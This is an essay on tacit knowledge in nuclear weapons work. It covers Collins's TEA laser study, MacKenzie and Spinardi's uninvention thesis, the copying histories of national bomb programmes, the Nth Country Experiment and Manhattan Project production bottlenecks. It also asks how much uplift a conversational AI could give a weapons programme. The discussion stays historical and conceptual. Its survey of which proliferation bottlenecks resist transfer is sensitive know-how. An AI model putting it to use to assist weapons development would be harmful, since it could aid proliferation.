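# Whether conversational AI can pass on the unwritten skills of nuclear weapons work

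## Tacit knowledge and the kinds of skill in weapons work

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words, numbers or drawings. A stranger can use explicit knowledge, such as a recipe, a wiring diagram or a table of results, without meeting its author. Most skilled work needs both. In the 1990s, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could, in a sense, "uninvent" them by failing to replace the people who hold it. If they are right, a published description of a weapon is far from enough to make one. Whether an AI model could supply the missing knowledge by coaching a learner in conversation depends on what kind of knowledge it is, since "tacit" covers several quite different kinds.

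The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he began from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot say how.

Writing for physicists, Polanyi explained why some knowledge is hard to put into words. He distinguished what a person attends to from the clues the person relies on in doing so. People can describe what they attend to, but they know the clues only by using them, and may be unsure or entirely ignorant of what those clues are. Polanyi argued in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that ordinary vision depends on such clues. A hand moving in front of the eyes would seem to keep changing size, shape and colour if the viewer did not take account of signals from the eye muscles and inner ear that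 he never notices. Attending to the clues does not help much, because they then lose their meaning, just as skilled typists slow down when they think about the keys.

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether "cannot tell" in Polanyi's slogan means that nobody can put all of their tacit knowledge into words at one time, or that nobody ever could. The difference matters to anyone hoping to teach the skill or to keep it from spreading.

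### The TEA laser study

Harry Collins, a sociologist now at University College London, approached tacit knowledge through groups rather than individual minds, and came to the subject more or less by accident. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi when he did his first study, and that a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) is a study of the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser made a good test case because it either worked or didn't, which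 made success easy to recognise, and because building one was not an enormous job. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using journal articles, preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved a person moving for a long period. A single visit was often not enough, and more visits and calls followed. One British group built what they took to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but they could not get it to run, could not explain why, and gave up.

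Some of this was rivalry. Hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But often the hosts themselves did not know what mattered. Collins gives the best-known example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, and the lead from it to the laser would then be too long for the laser to work. Builders who had visited a successful laboratory copied its awkward metal frame, which held the capacitor up near the laser, and so got a short lead without necessarily knowing that they needed one.

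Bad advice spread by the same routes. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. But another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not comparing notes wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

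Collins's study of seven laboratories shows that a healthy, growing literature can leave out what a competent reader needs without either the authors or the reader noticing. It does not prove that the knowledge could not be written down. Collins chose a young, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easiest to see there, and he allowed that somebody might yet build the laser from published accounts. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and one American laboratory set out to follow it, though its staff first telephoned the authors.

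Thornton objects, on more philosophical grounds, that the short lead may not have been knowledge at all, because nobody was paying attention to its length and it was passed on simply by copying. That seems fair as a point about the word "knowledge", but a builder who didn't copy the short lead could still end up with a laser that didn't work.

Scientists twice told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser of its own. This finding is directly relevant to AI because a language model also has many particulars but has built nothing.

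### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

After working on tacit knowledge for decades, Collins decided that he had been treating several different things as one. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. The book distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge by how it can be passed on. Explicit knowledge can travel through "middle persons or middle things" (quoted in Amidon 2022, *Troubling the Tacit*), while tacit knowledge requires direct contact with somebody who has it. All tacit knowledge therefore feels alike to learners, because they have to spend time with people who have it.

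**Relational tacit knowledge** is what people could tell but don't. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that they know anything worth mentioning. They may also not realise that the other person lacks some essential fact, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Sometimes they need the object at hand to point at. Collins says that people can make such knowledge explicit easily enough, "at least a bit at a time". Until someone does, learners get it by working alongside those who have it. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this sort, including the length of the lead, which physicists later understood and described in terms of inductance, an electrical property of the wire.

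However, a craft that keeps changing will always have some relational knowledge that has not been written up. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, point out that as old relational knowledge gets written up, people at the front of a field are inventing new practices that nobody has written up yet.

**Somatic tacit knowledge** belongs to the body and brain. The standard example, used by Polanyi and later by Collins, is balancing on a bicycle. Riders keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are falling. According to Polanyi's formula, a rider at speed v with an angle of imbalance α must follow a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. The formula is correct and explicit, but it is useless to a child on a first bicycle, who can't estimate the angle, work out the radius and steer to it before falling. The ability comes from practice,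 usually with someone running alongside.

No human can ride a bicycle by following the formula, but Collins argues, in a passage that Thornton quotes, that a robot with much faster reactions might, so this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". On that view, science can describe a somatic skill, and engineers can even build a machine that performs it, but the description still can't teach the skill to a person. Reviewers have found this point difficult. Amidon takes somatic knowledge to be the kind that people cannot make explicit, whereas Collins holds that they can in principle explicate it, as they can relational knowledge. Both positions make sense, because an engineer can use the explanation but a rider can't.

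Thornton thinks this is a muddle, and sees no reason why the existence of a cycling robot should change what a human rider knows. He thinks Collins has slipped from discussing the rider's knowledge to discussing the task of riding. The criticism looks right, and it is useful here because weapons work raises a question about people and a separate one about the task, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether words can train a novice's hands, which can draw on existing research into how people learn movements. The second is whether a machine can do the work, so that nobody's hands need training.

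**Collective tacit knowledge** is judgment that belongs to a community. Collins wrote in a magazine article, excerpted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), that balance is not enough for cycling in traffic. Riders also have to understand what drivers expect, when a driver is leaving a gap for them, and which rules people bend. These conventions differ from place to place, so negotiating a junction varies between countries more than changing gear does.

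Language is Collins's other example, because no single speaker decides what counts as correct and the standard keeps changing. He similarly argues that machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, a standard shared by bakers and the people who eat bread.

Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a critique of their detectors by a university physics professor. One called it professionally done, but they all declined to pursue it. Their stated reasons included its style, an unfamiliar journal and author, and an old-fashioned hostility to relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that almost none of these criteria are written down. Physicists absorb them over a long apprenticeship, largely by talking to other physicists.

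Collins says that collective knowledge cannot be written down "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may yet explain the social scientifically. People acquire it by taking part. The philosopher Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, does not accept that a group holds the knowledge. He argues that a fully social account of how individuals come to understand one another explains the same things. If Turner is right, a well-trained person who leaves a community might take a good part of its judgment with them. On Collins's view, that knowledge belongs to the community, and the person would still need the community to keep it current.

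### The work itself

Nuclear weapons work involves several trades. Plants produce the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Metalworkers, chemists and machinists make parts from it and from many other materials. Physicists and engineers design the weapon, which today takes years of calculation and argument, and technicians assemble it under strict safety rules. Other specialists assess whether it will work and stay safe as it ages. In the United States they have done this without explosive tests since the 1990s, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. According to Collins, the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. He warns against assigning a single kind to each trade, such as bodily skill to machinists and community knowledge to designers, having seen a reviewer classify a master craftsman's skill as only one kind. A machinist has all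 three, with trained hands, knowledge of a particular machine that nobody thought to write down, and a sense shared with colleagues of when a part is good enough.

### Conversational AI and uplift

A conversational AI is a large language model that people use through dialogue. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further on which answers people want. Many models now also accept images, sound or video. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) recounts an older approach to capturing expertise, the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, in which programmers interviewed specialists and tried to turn what they said into rules. That method could capture only what experts could be brought to say. A language model can also pick up patterns that are spread across thousands of documents but that no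 author ever stated as a rule.

Conversational AI also differs from a manual, whose author has to guess what readers will not know. A model can answer the learner's own question, prompt for details of what the learner has done so far, point out a wrong assumption, and explain the thing again at a different level. The visitors to the laser laboratories did not know what to ask, and their hosts did not know what to mention. A patient questioner might have helped both. But a model can pass on only what it has found or can work out, and much of the written record of weapons work is also secret.

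Collins's own research on collective knowledge gives reasons both to believe and to doubt that language alone can pass on a craft. He holds that after long immersion in a specialist group's talk, an outsider can become indistinguishable from a member when members question him, even if he has never done the work. Collins calls this ability interactional expertise. But the test is itself a conversation, so it cannot show that the outsider could build anything. Collins and Thorne also observe that models learn mainly from writing, while a research community forms its judgment in speech, among small groups that do not invite models in. Better reasoning would not by itself give models access to those conversations. Collins and Thorne do imagine a model sitting among physicists for years, as Collins did, but they think it would still lack what he lacked, the general training in physics that the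 others already had.

None of this measures how much difference a model makes in practice. Researchers call that difference **uplift**, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than a similar person achieves with ordinary resources such as the internet. If forty of a hundred novices finish a task using the internet, and fifty of a hundred similar novices finish it using the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model may explain a technique clearly and still give no uplift, if a textbook and a few videos would have worked as well. The result also depends on what the novices have to do, since answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out.

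The laser builders needed someone who had done the job to tell them things, show them things, and help them pick up how a working laboratory went about it. A conversational model can tell people things and, increasingly, show them some things. Which of the three kinds of tacit knowledge (relational, somatic and collective) can it pass on through dialogue?

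## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

People who write about disarmament usually assume that nobody can unlearn how to make the bomb. One group of prominent American defence scholars compared its discovery to that of fire. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disagreed in a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They thought the comparison treated science as a pile of written results that only grows.

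Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, and documents cannot carry it.
3. If design and production stop for long enough, the people who hold the knowledge retire and die without successors, and the knowledge goes with them.
4. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them, even with the old drawings and some surviving bombs to look at.

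MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a pause of two generations would be long enough. They do not discuss whether such a pause is likely or desirable. They compare the result to flint knapping, the Stone Age craft of chipping tools from flint. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill, but they had to work it out by practice and cannot be sure that they knap as their ancestors did. Relearning a lost skill may be no easier than learning it the first time.

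Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the first bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical matters that had looked simple turned out to be hard. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, who described relying on judgment that no textbook or computer program contained. Some had a motive to say so, since designers were then arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that the work required such judgment.

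### Their own qualifications

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim less than the word "uninvention" suggests. They accept that nobody is likely to forget that the bomb is possible. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that the task was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale, and Hiroshima showed that it could be done. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, testified that year that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off" (quoted in Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). Later programmes also knew which broad approaches had worked and could spend their money on those.

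Some of the skills a weapons programme needs can also be learned in nuclear power and conventional explosives research. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, concluded that nuclear states almost never recruited foreign experts for significant work and relied instead on their own citizens. Many sent young scientists abroad, often to civil laboratories, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. This supports the idea that skill travels with people, but most of what these scientists learned abroad was civil, so their countries must have developed much of the weapons-specific skill at home.

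Another objection is black-boxing, which means that a country can now buy machines to do work that early bomb-makers did by hand or with equipment they had to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer with the example of Iraq, whose programme international inspectors dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and a great deal of Western equipment. After about fifteen years it still had no settled, practical design, and one assessment called its shortage of skilled people its "nuclear Achilles heel". But Iraq also had other troubles, since Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and left it with a harder way of getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction.

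They also could not rule out a cruder route to a bomb, because every well-documented programme had wanted its first bomb to lead to a proper arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a crude but working bomb. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which gave more weight to the skills such a group would lack. No such group is known to have tried. Tacit knowledge seems to matter less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, which three of the four countries that followed the United States made faster than the Americans had.

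### The record of copying

If documents were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb and the material to make it should have found it easy to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at what happened when other countries, and a second American laboratory, set out to make weapons. The dates they give allow a rough comparison.

| Programme | Start to first successful test | Help on paper | Help from people who had designed a bomb |
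|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Los Alamos) | 1942–1945 | No earlier bomb to copy | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Detailed description and diagram of the US bomb | None |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Manual compiled from memory | Veterans of Los Alamos |
| United States (Livermore) | 1952–1955 | Los Alamos's records | A few of the staff |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known | None known |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Scraps left by Soviet advisers | Soviet designers who said little |
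| Pakistan | about 1974–unknown | Reportedly a tested Chinese design | Unknown |

**The Soviet Union** had the best documents. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had worked on central parts of the plutonium bomb, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed account of it. Later that year the account reached Yuli Khariton, who led Soviet bomb design, and a few trusted colleagues. They had begun their own design but decided it was safer to copy one that worked. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He recalled that Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments", and the engineering gave them the most trouble. The finished bomb was very close to the American one.

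Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought more highly of the spies' contribution. He told a party official that their reports let him bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book. The two men may have had different savings in mind. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that Fuchs's material let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches at once, so it could have saved a lot of time in choosing an approach but not much in carrying it out. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage. By those estimates, the stolen papers saved a substantial two or three years, even though they could not convey the skill.

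Secrecy and distrust, rather than tacit knowledge, caused some of the repeated work. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let the physicists research them independently. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, suspected for years that the intelligence was a trap. People who do not know that an answer exists, or do not trust it, will work it out again even if someone else has written it down clearly.

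The Soviet Union also had to build an industry. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway points out that in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium, and that Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium. Khariton helped to find a hidden stock of uranium in Germany, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

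More than twenty of Britain's scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they had left the written records behind, and Congress ended the collaboration in 1946. The veterans compiled a manual from memory. Klaus Fuchs, who had not yet been exposed as a spy, was especially helpful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he had taken papers away with him. The veterans hoped to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work" but mostly failed. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle clearly, but none of them had seen every part of the work, and they knew what the components should be like but did not know how to make them. In 1944 planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, including more than 1,000 working on the weapon alone.

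Britain clearly lacked something besides fissile material, but the five years it took have explanations other than missing unwritten skills. Other parts of government were unwilling to release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on plutonium. Some of what the British lacked was written down, such as experimental results in American files, and they had to repeat those measurements. They also stopped copying the American design. William Penney, the project's head, changed the design in 1950 because the British considered it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board, and the team changed it again in 1951.

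Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, notes that the Soviet and British bomb programs both drew on Klaus Fuchs, the Soviets through his papers and the British by working with him in person. The Soviets took a year less to build a bomb. Stalin's priorities probably explain the difference, but it still counts somewhat against the view that experts are much more useful than documents.

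France had no veterans of bomb design and no design to copy. A few French scientists had taken part in the wartime project, but they worked on producing fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that France tried to copy another country's bomb. The government committed itself to building one in 1954, after Britain's test had shown that a country didn't have to be a superpower to succeed. By 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in two years. France tested a weapon in 1960. The French case is therefore little help in judging how hard copying is, but it does show a team without veterans taking about as long as a British team that had them. France also had political opposition to overcome, and more published science to draw on than Britain had in 1947.

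China expected much more help than it got. The Soviet Union promised a prototype bomb in 1957 and then broke the promise, though it did supply a reactor, design data for a uranium plant and training for thousands of nuclear engineers. Chinese colleagues remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, two of them left behind some shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use. China took about nine years to build a bomb, with the labour of several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants trained to look for uranium. Nine years is unsurprising for a poor country that had just lost its main supplier of technology. The designers' silence is better evidence for the argument, because experienced people in the same building as the learners passed on very little, having decided not to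 talk.

Livermore, in California, deserves the closest look because it did not have to build an industry. The United States set it up in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos and supplied it with fissile material from the national stock. Staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and bad feeling between the laboratories hindered cooperation. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed. One left the bomb's tower standing, and Los Alamos photographers took pictures of it before Livermore staff could pull it down with a jeep. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first successful test came in March 1955.

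Livermore's failures are weaker evidence than they seem that records are not enough, because the laboratory had chosen not to repeat what Los Alamos had done. It was trying an unusual material in the hope of making smaller weapons, and Dennis counts that ambition as part of the reason for the failures. An experienced team might have failed with the same idea, or might have known better than to try it. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against any strong claim that only insiders can design a bomb.

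Pakistan's case would settle the question if anyone could check the facts. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a warhead that had already worked in a test, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook design did not mean you could make a cake on the first try. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If all this is true, Pakistan was slow even with a tested design and some of the uranium it needed. But the programme was secret, and most of the story comes from officials and news reports. Pakistan also had not tested a weapon when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, so there was no public date to show when it had succeeded.

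### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore also ran the best-known test of what people can learn from published sources. In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. In 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon without secret information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

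The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that has obtained the surviving reports. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical support, but they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. Managers feared that the physicists could otherwise tell from an expert's raised eyebrow when they were going wrong. The laboratory expected the job to take a year, but it took three years of part-time work, or about three person-years. The physicists could have finished sooner with a simpler type of bomb, but they found the harder one more interesting.

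Whether the design would have worked is still partly secret. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, guessed that the explosion would have been much weaker. Censors had removed the laboratory's verdict from the report, but the passages they left show that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers. The reviewers also thought the physicists were too confident in their prediction.

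Papers made public since then support Frank. In his introduction to the secret briefings that followed, he said that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice at the time called the design "workable". "Success" is a vague word, and the calculations behind it are not public. Still, the laboratory's people seem to have thought that the three physicists had done what it asked.

Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and several hundred staff. Nobody produced fissile material, shaped parts or assembled anything, so the experiment could not reveal the problems that delayed the British. It does suggest that by 1967 an able physicist could learn the principles of a basic weapon from a library, without meeting a designer. This weakens the claim that designing simple weapons depends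 on apprenticeship.

The physicists did bring some tacit knowledge, since doctoral research teaches people how to work on problems with no known answer. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. Although he thought the experiment had worked, he also told his audiences that most technical people would find "the transfer of knowledge and understanding" much harder than the transfer of a few blueprints.

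### Does slow copying prove tacit knowledge?

Slow copying would be expected if tacit knowledge mattered, but also if it did not matter at all and reactors simply took years to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. Every programme they studied except Livermore had to produce its fissile material while it was designing the weapon, so they cannot tell how long the design alone would have taken. The programmes also differed in urgency, money and equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to say that designing a bomb takes any particular number of years, and the dates in the table do not support such a figure.

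The problems people ran into are more informative than the time they took. A shortage of uranium explains why the British had to wait for plutonium, but not why people who could list every component still had to work out how to make some of them. Knowledge missing from the documents need not be tacit, however. The physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that was already in metallurgy or engineering textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history suggests that the missing knowledge was tacit, but they say so tentatively because the historians they relied on had not been asking this question.

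Much of what the British and Chinese lacked seems to have been what Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. American or Soviet weapons scientists could have told them a good part of it if the law or the government had allowed it. This matters for uninvention because a laboratory whose experts were retiring could interview them and write down what they could explain. Only the skills that are hard to write down would then be at risk, and the cases of copying rarely show which skills those were.

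There is another gap between the evidence and the conclusion, because no country in the table had stopped making weapons for two generations and then tried to start again. Each was learning to make them for the first time, or for the first time on its own, while somebody else was still making them. The cases show that knowledge is hard to pass on, and MacKenzie and Spinardi infer from this that it would be hard to recover. That is reasonable, but the same cases suggest how long recovery might take. The wartime Americans needed about three years with nobody to copy, and China needed nine. On that record, a rich state that had forgotten how to make the bomb might have one again within a decade.

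MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction because the need for it slows weapons development. They hope that, with good inspectors, the delay would be long enough for someone to notice the attempt. Dennis likewise expects missing skill to delay a programme rather than stop it. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) makes uninvention part of a broader idea, the "unmaking" of a weapons complex. He distinguishes weak decline, in which a country stops making the weapons but keeps the people and plants, from strong decline, in which those are gone and the institutions around them have broken down. He thinks a state determined to do whatever it takes could probably rearm even after strong decline.

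### A teacher that has read everything and done nothing

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote long before conversational AI, though they called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Their thesis fairly clearly implies that a model trained on everything publicly available, but with no experience of making anything, should help a new programme in much the way that Fuchs's papers helped the Soviets. It could explain the physics, steer people away from approaches that had failed elsewhere, and give them confidence that the work was worth doing. With such a model, the Nth Country physicists might have finished their reading much sooner. Once people began making things, the model should save them less time, and they would still need a large staff of specialists and many failed attempts.

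Under the thesis, the learners could still succeed, since Los Alamos did so without a teacher. The question is how much of the work done at Los Alamos a teacher would let the learners skip.

None of the historical cases quite matches a model, however. Khariton's engineers could not get further explanation from Fuchs's papers when they got stuck, and the Soviet designers in China could have answered questions but would not. The British team of 1947 came closest to being a willing, well-informed adviser with little practical experience. Its members had seen far more than any outsider and would happily have told their colleagues everything they knew. But they could describe only the finished form and purpose of parts they had never made themselves, and someone still had to work out how to make them. A model would do better than they did only where someone who had made such things, in weapons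 work or another trade, had written down how and the model had read it.

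## Production problems that historians trace to unwritten skill

The British veterans of Los Alamos could describe the bomb's parts but could not say how to make them. The Americans who made those parts had to learn on the job, because, as Dennis points out, the builders of the first bomb had no tacit knowledge of bomb-making to inherit. They did bring other skills. Dennis says that nearly every technically minded man in interwar America was a radio amateur, so the project's experimenters already knew how to solder, read a circuit diagram and work out what was wrong with a vacuum tube.

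The planners thought that producing enough uranium or plutonium would be the hard part. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The planners were right that the materials would be hard to produce, but they often misjudged which jobs would cause trouble. People have since cited several of these production problems as examples of unwritten skill, but some are much better examples than others.

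### The calutron operators at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which a bomb needs, from the much more common uranium-238. It used calutrons, large magnetic machines that Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had developed from its cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Cyclotrons were already known to be hard to copy. Lawrence's group published many papers about them, but according to Dennis, only people who had built one could build another somewhere else. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

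Each calutron had a control panel where an operator adjusted knobs to keep the output high. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, recalls in *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007) that this was "a very complicated, tricky process", and that Berkeley let only people with PhDs run its machines. Y-12 had 1,152 calutrons, according to the National Archives' *The Calutron Girls*. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the uranium and plutonium plants, worried he might need "hundreds or even thousands of PhDs" to operate the calutrons, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025).

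Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran the plant, hired young women instead, many of them straight out of high school. Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they had worked out how to operate it, then handed it over to Tennessee Eastman, which trained the women. Nobody told the women what the machines were for, and one cover story was that the plant made a catalyst for petrol. Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940* describes how Ruth Huddleston, aged nineteen, was watching her meters and dials when her supervisor announced that the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

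The women were very good at it. Nichols remembered telling Lawrence that they were producing more than his PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but when they checked, Nichols was right. Lawrence said the scientists just weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women won the contest that followed.

Accounts of the contest differ. According to the National Archives, Lawrence declared it because he believed his scientists could beat the "hillbilly girls". The Tennessee Encyclopedia places the losing scientists at Berkeley, but Nichols was talking about people who had come to Oak Ridge to start up the machines. Nichols gives no output figures, so it is hard to know how large the difference was or whether the two sides had equally good machines. Managers also had reason to enjoy telling the story, and Nichols says it greatly improved morale.

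The accounts differ more over why the women won. Nichols thought they won because they were "trained like soldiers" and the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials. Rockwell thought the women "just had a feel for it". He compared them to a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old Model T with his fingertips. Sometimes, he said, a PhD would try to improve the settings, and the output would fall until the operator took over again. The Department of Energy gives both reasons, saying that the women called a supervisor when something went wrong and had a better touch with the dials.

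Only Rockwell's explanation depends on tacit knowledge. If he was right, the operators had built up what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge through practice. Practice could be enough to explain their skill, since an operator who spent every shift at the same kind of panel would get far more of it than a physicist who stopped by. If Nichols was right, the women won largely because they did as their trainers had told them, and the contest was a success for explicit knowledge. By then somebody had worked out how to run a calutron well enough to put it into instructions, so a school-leaver could learn a job that had once seemed to need a PhD.

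Both explanations may be partly true. In either case, the women did not replace the scientists, because someone still had to find out how each new unit behaved and deal with the faults that the operators reported. An operator also had to learn which dial movements to report to a supervisor. She may have started with a trainer's rule and developed something closer to Collins's collective tacit knowledge as she picked up what the people around her considered normal.

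### The diffusion barrier

Another large uranium plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, used gaseous diffusion. It pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily, so the gas became a little richer in uranium-235 at each barrier.

The planners knew that the barrier would be difficult, but they expected to have one by the time the plant was ready for it. Construction started in 1943, before anyone could manufacture an adequate barrier. Researchers at Columbia University could make promising samples, but larger-scale production gave uneven results. Engineers at Kellex, the company designing the plant, developed a different version. In January 1944 General Groves decided to use it, although this meant re-equipping a factory in Illinois that had been preparing to make the earlier one. Harold Urey, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who led the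 Columbia research, strongly opposed the decision. The first parts of K-25 began operating about a year later.

The people who solved the problem worked for a university, an engineering company and several manufacturers. The solution spread as they moved between laboratories, pilot plants and the factory, so they must have shared a good deal of what Collins calls relational knowledge in conversation. The Columbia researchers may also have had habits of handling their samples that they never thought to mention. But a factory has problems that never come up when a few people make samples by hand, and the researchers could not have explained how to solve problems they had not met. Most of the delay seems to have occurred because nobody yet knew how to solve them.

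### Sealing fuel at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in the world's first large nuclear reactors. Before workers could load uranium fuel into a reactor, they had to seal each piece in a metal can to keep the cooling water away from it. The seal had to be very good, because one failed can might force the operators to shut down the reactor. The builders went ahead with the reactors before anyone had a reliable way to seal the cans.

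Scientists in Chicago and engineers from DuPont, which built and ran Hanford, tried one canning method after another. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the government's first public account of the bomb project, recalled that when he visited Chicago he could tell how the work was going by how gloomy everyone looked. The teams had a workable method by the summer of 1944, shortly before the first reactor started up in September.

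DuPont then had to get its production workers to do the same careful job repeatedly. Tacit knowledge is most likely to have mattered at this stage. Workers could learn the steps from a written procedure, but they would still have needed practice to do them consistently, and inspectors would have had to agree on what a good can looked like. During the long search before that, nobody in Chicago or at DuPont had a skill that the others were failing to pick up.

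### Explosive castings at Los Alamos

The plutonium bomb depended on explosive charges that would squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. Los Alamos had hoped to use a simpler type of bomb and assigned only a small staff to this one until 1944, when it became clear that the simpler type would not work with plutonium. Dennis notes that researchers were pouring and moulding the charges before they knew whether the idea would work.

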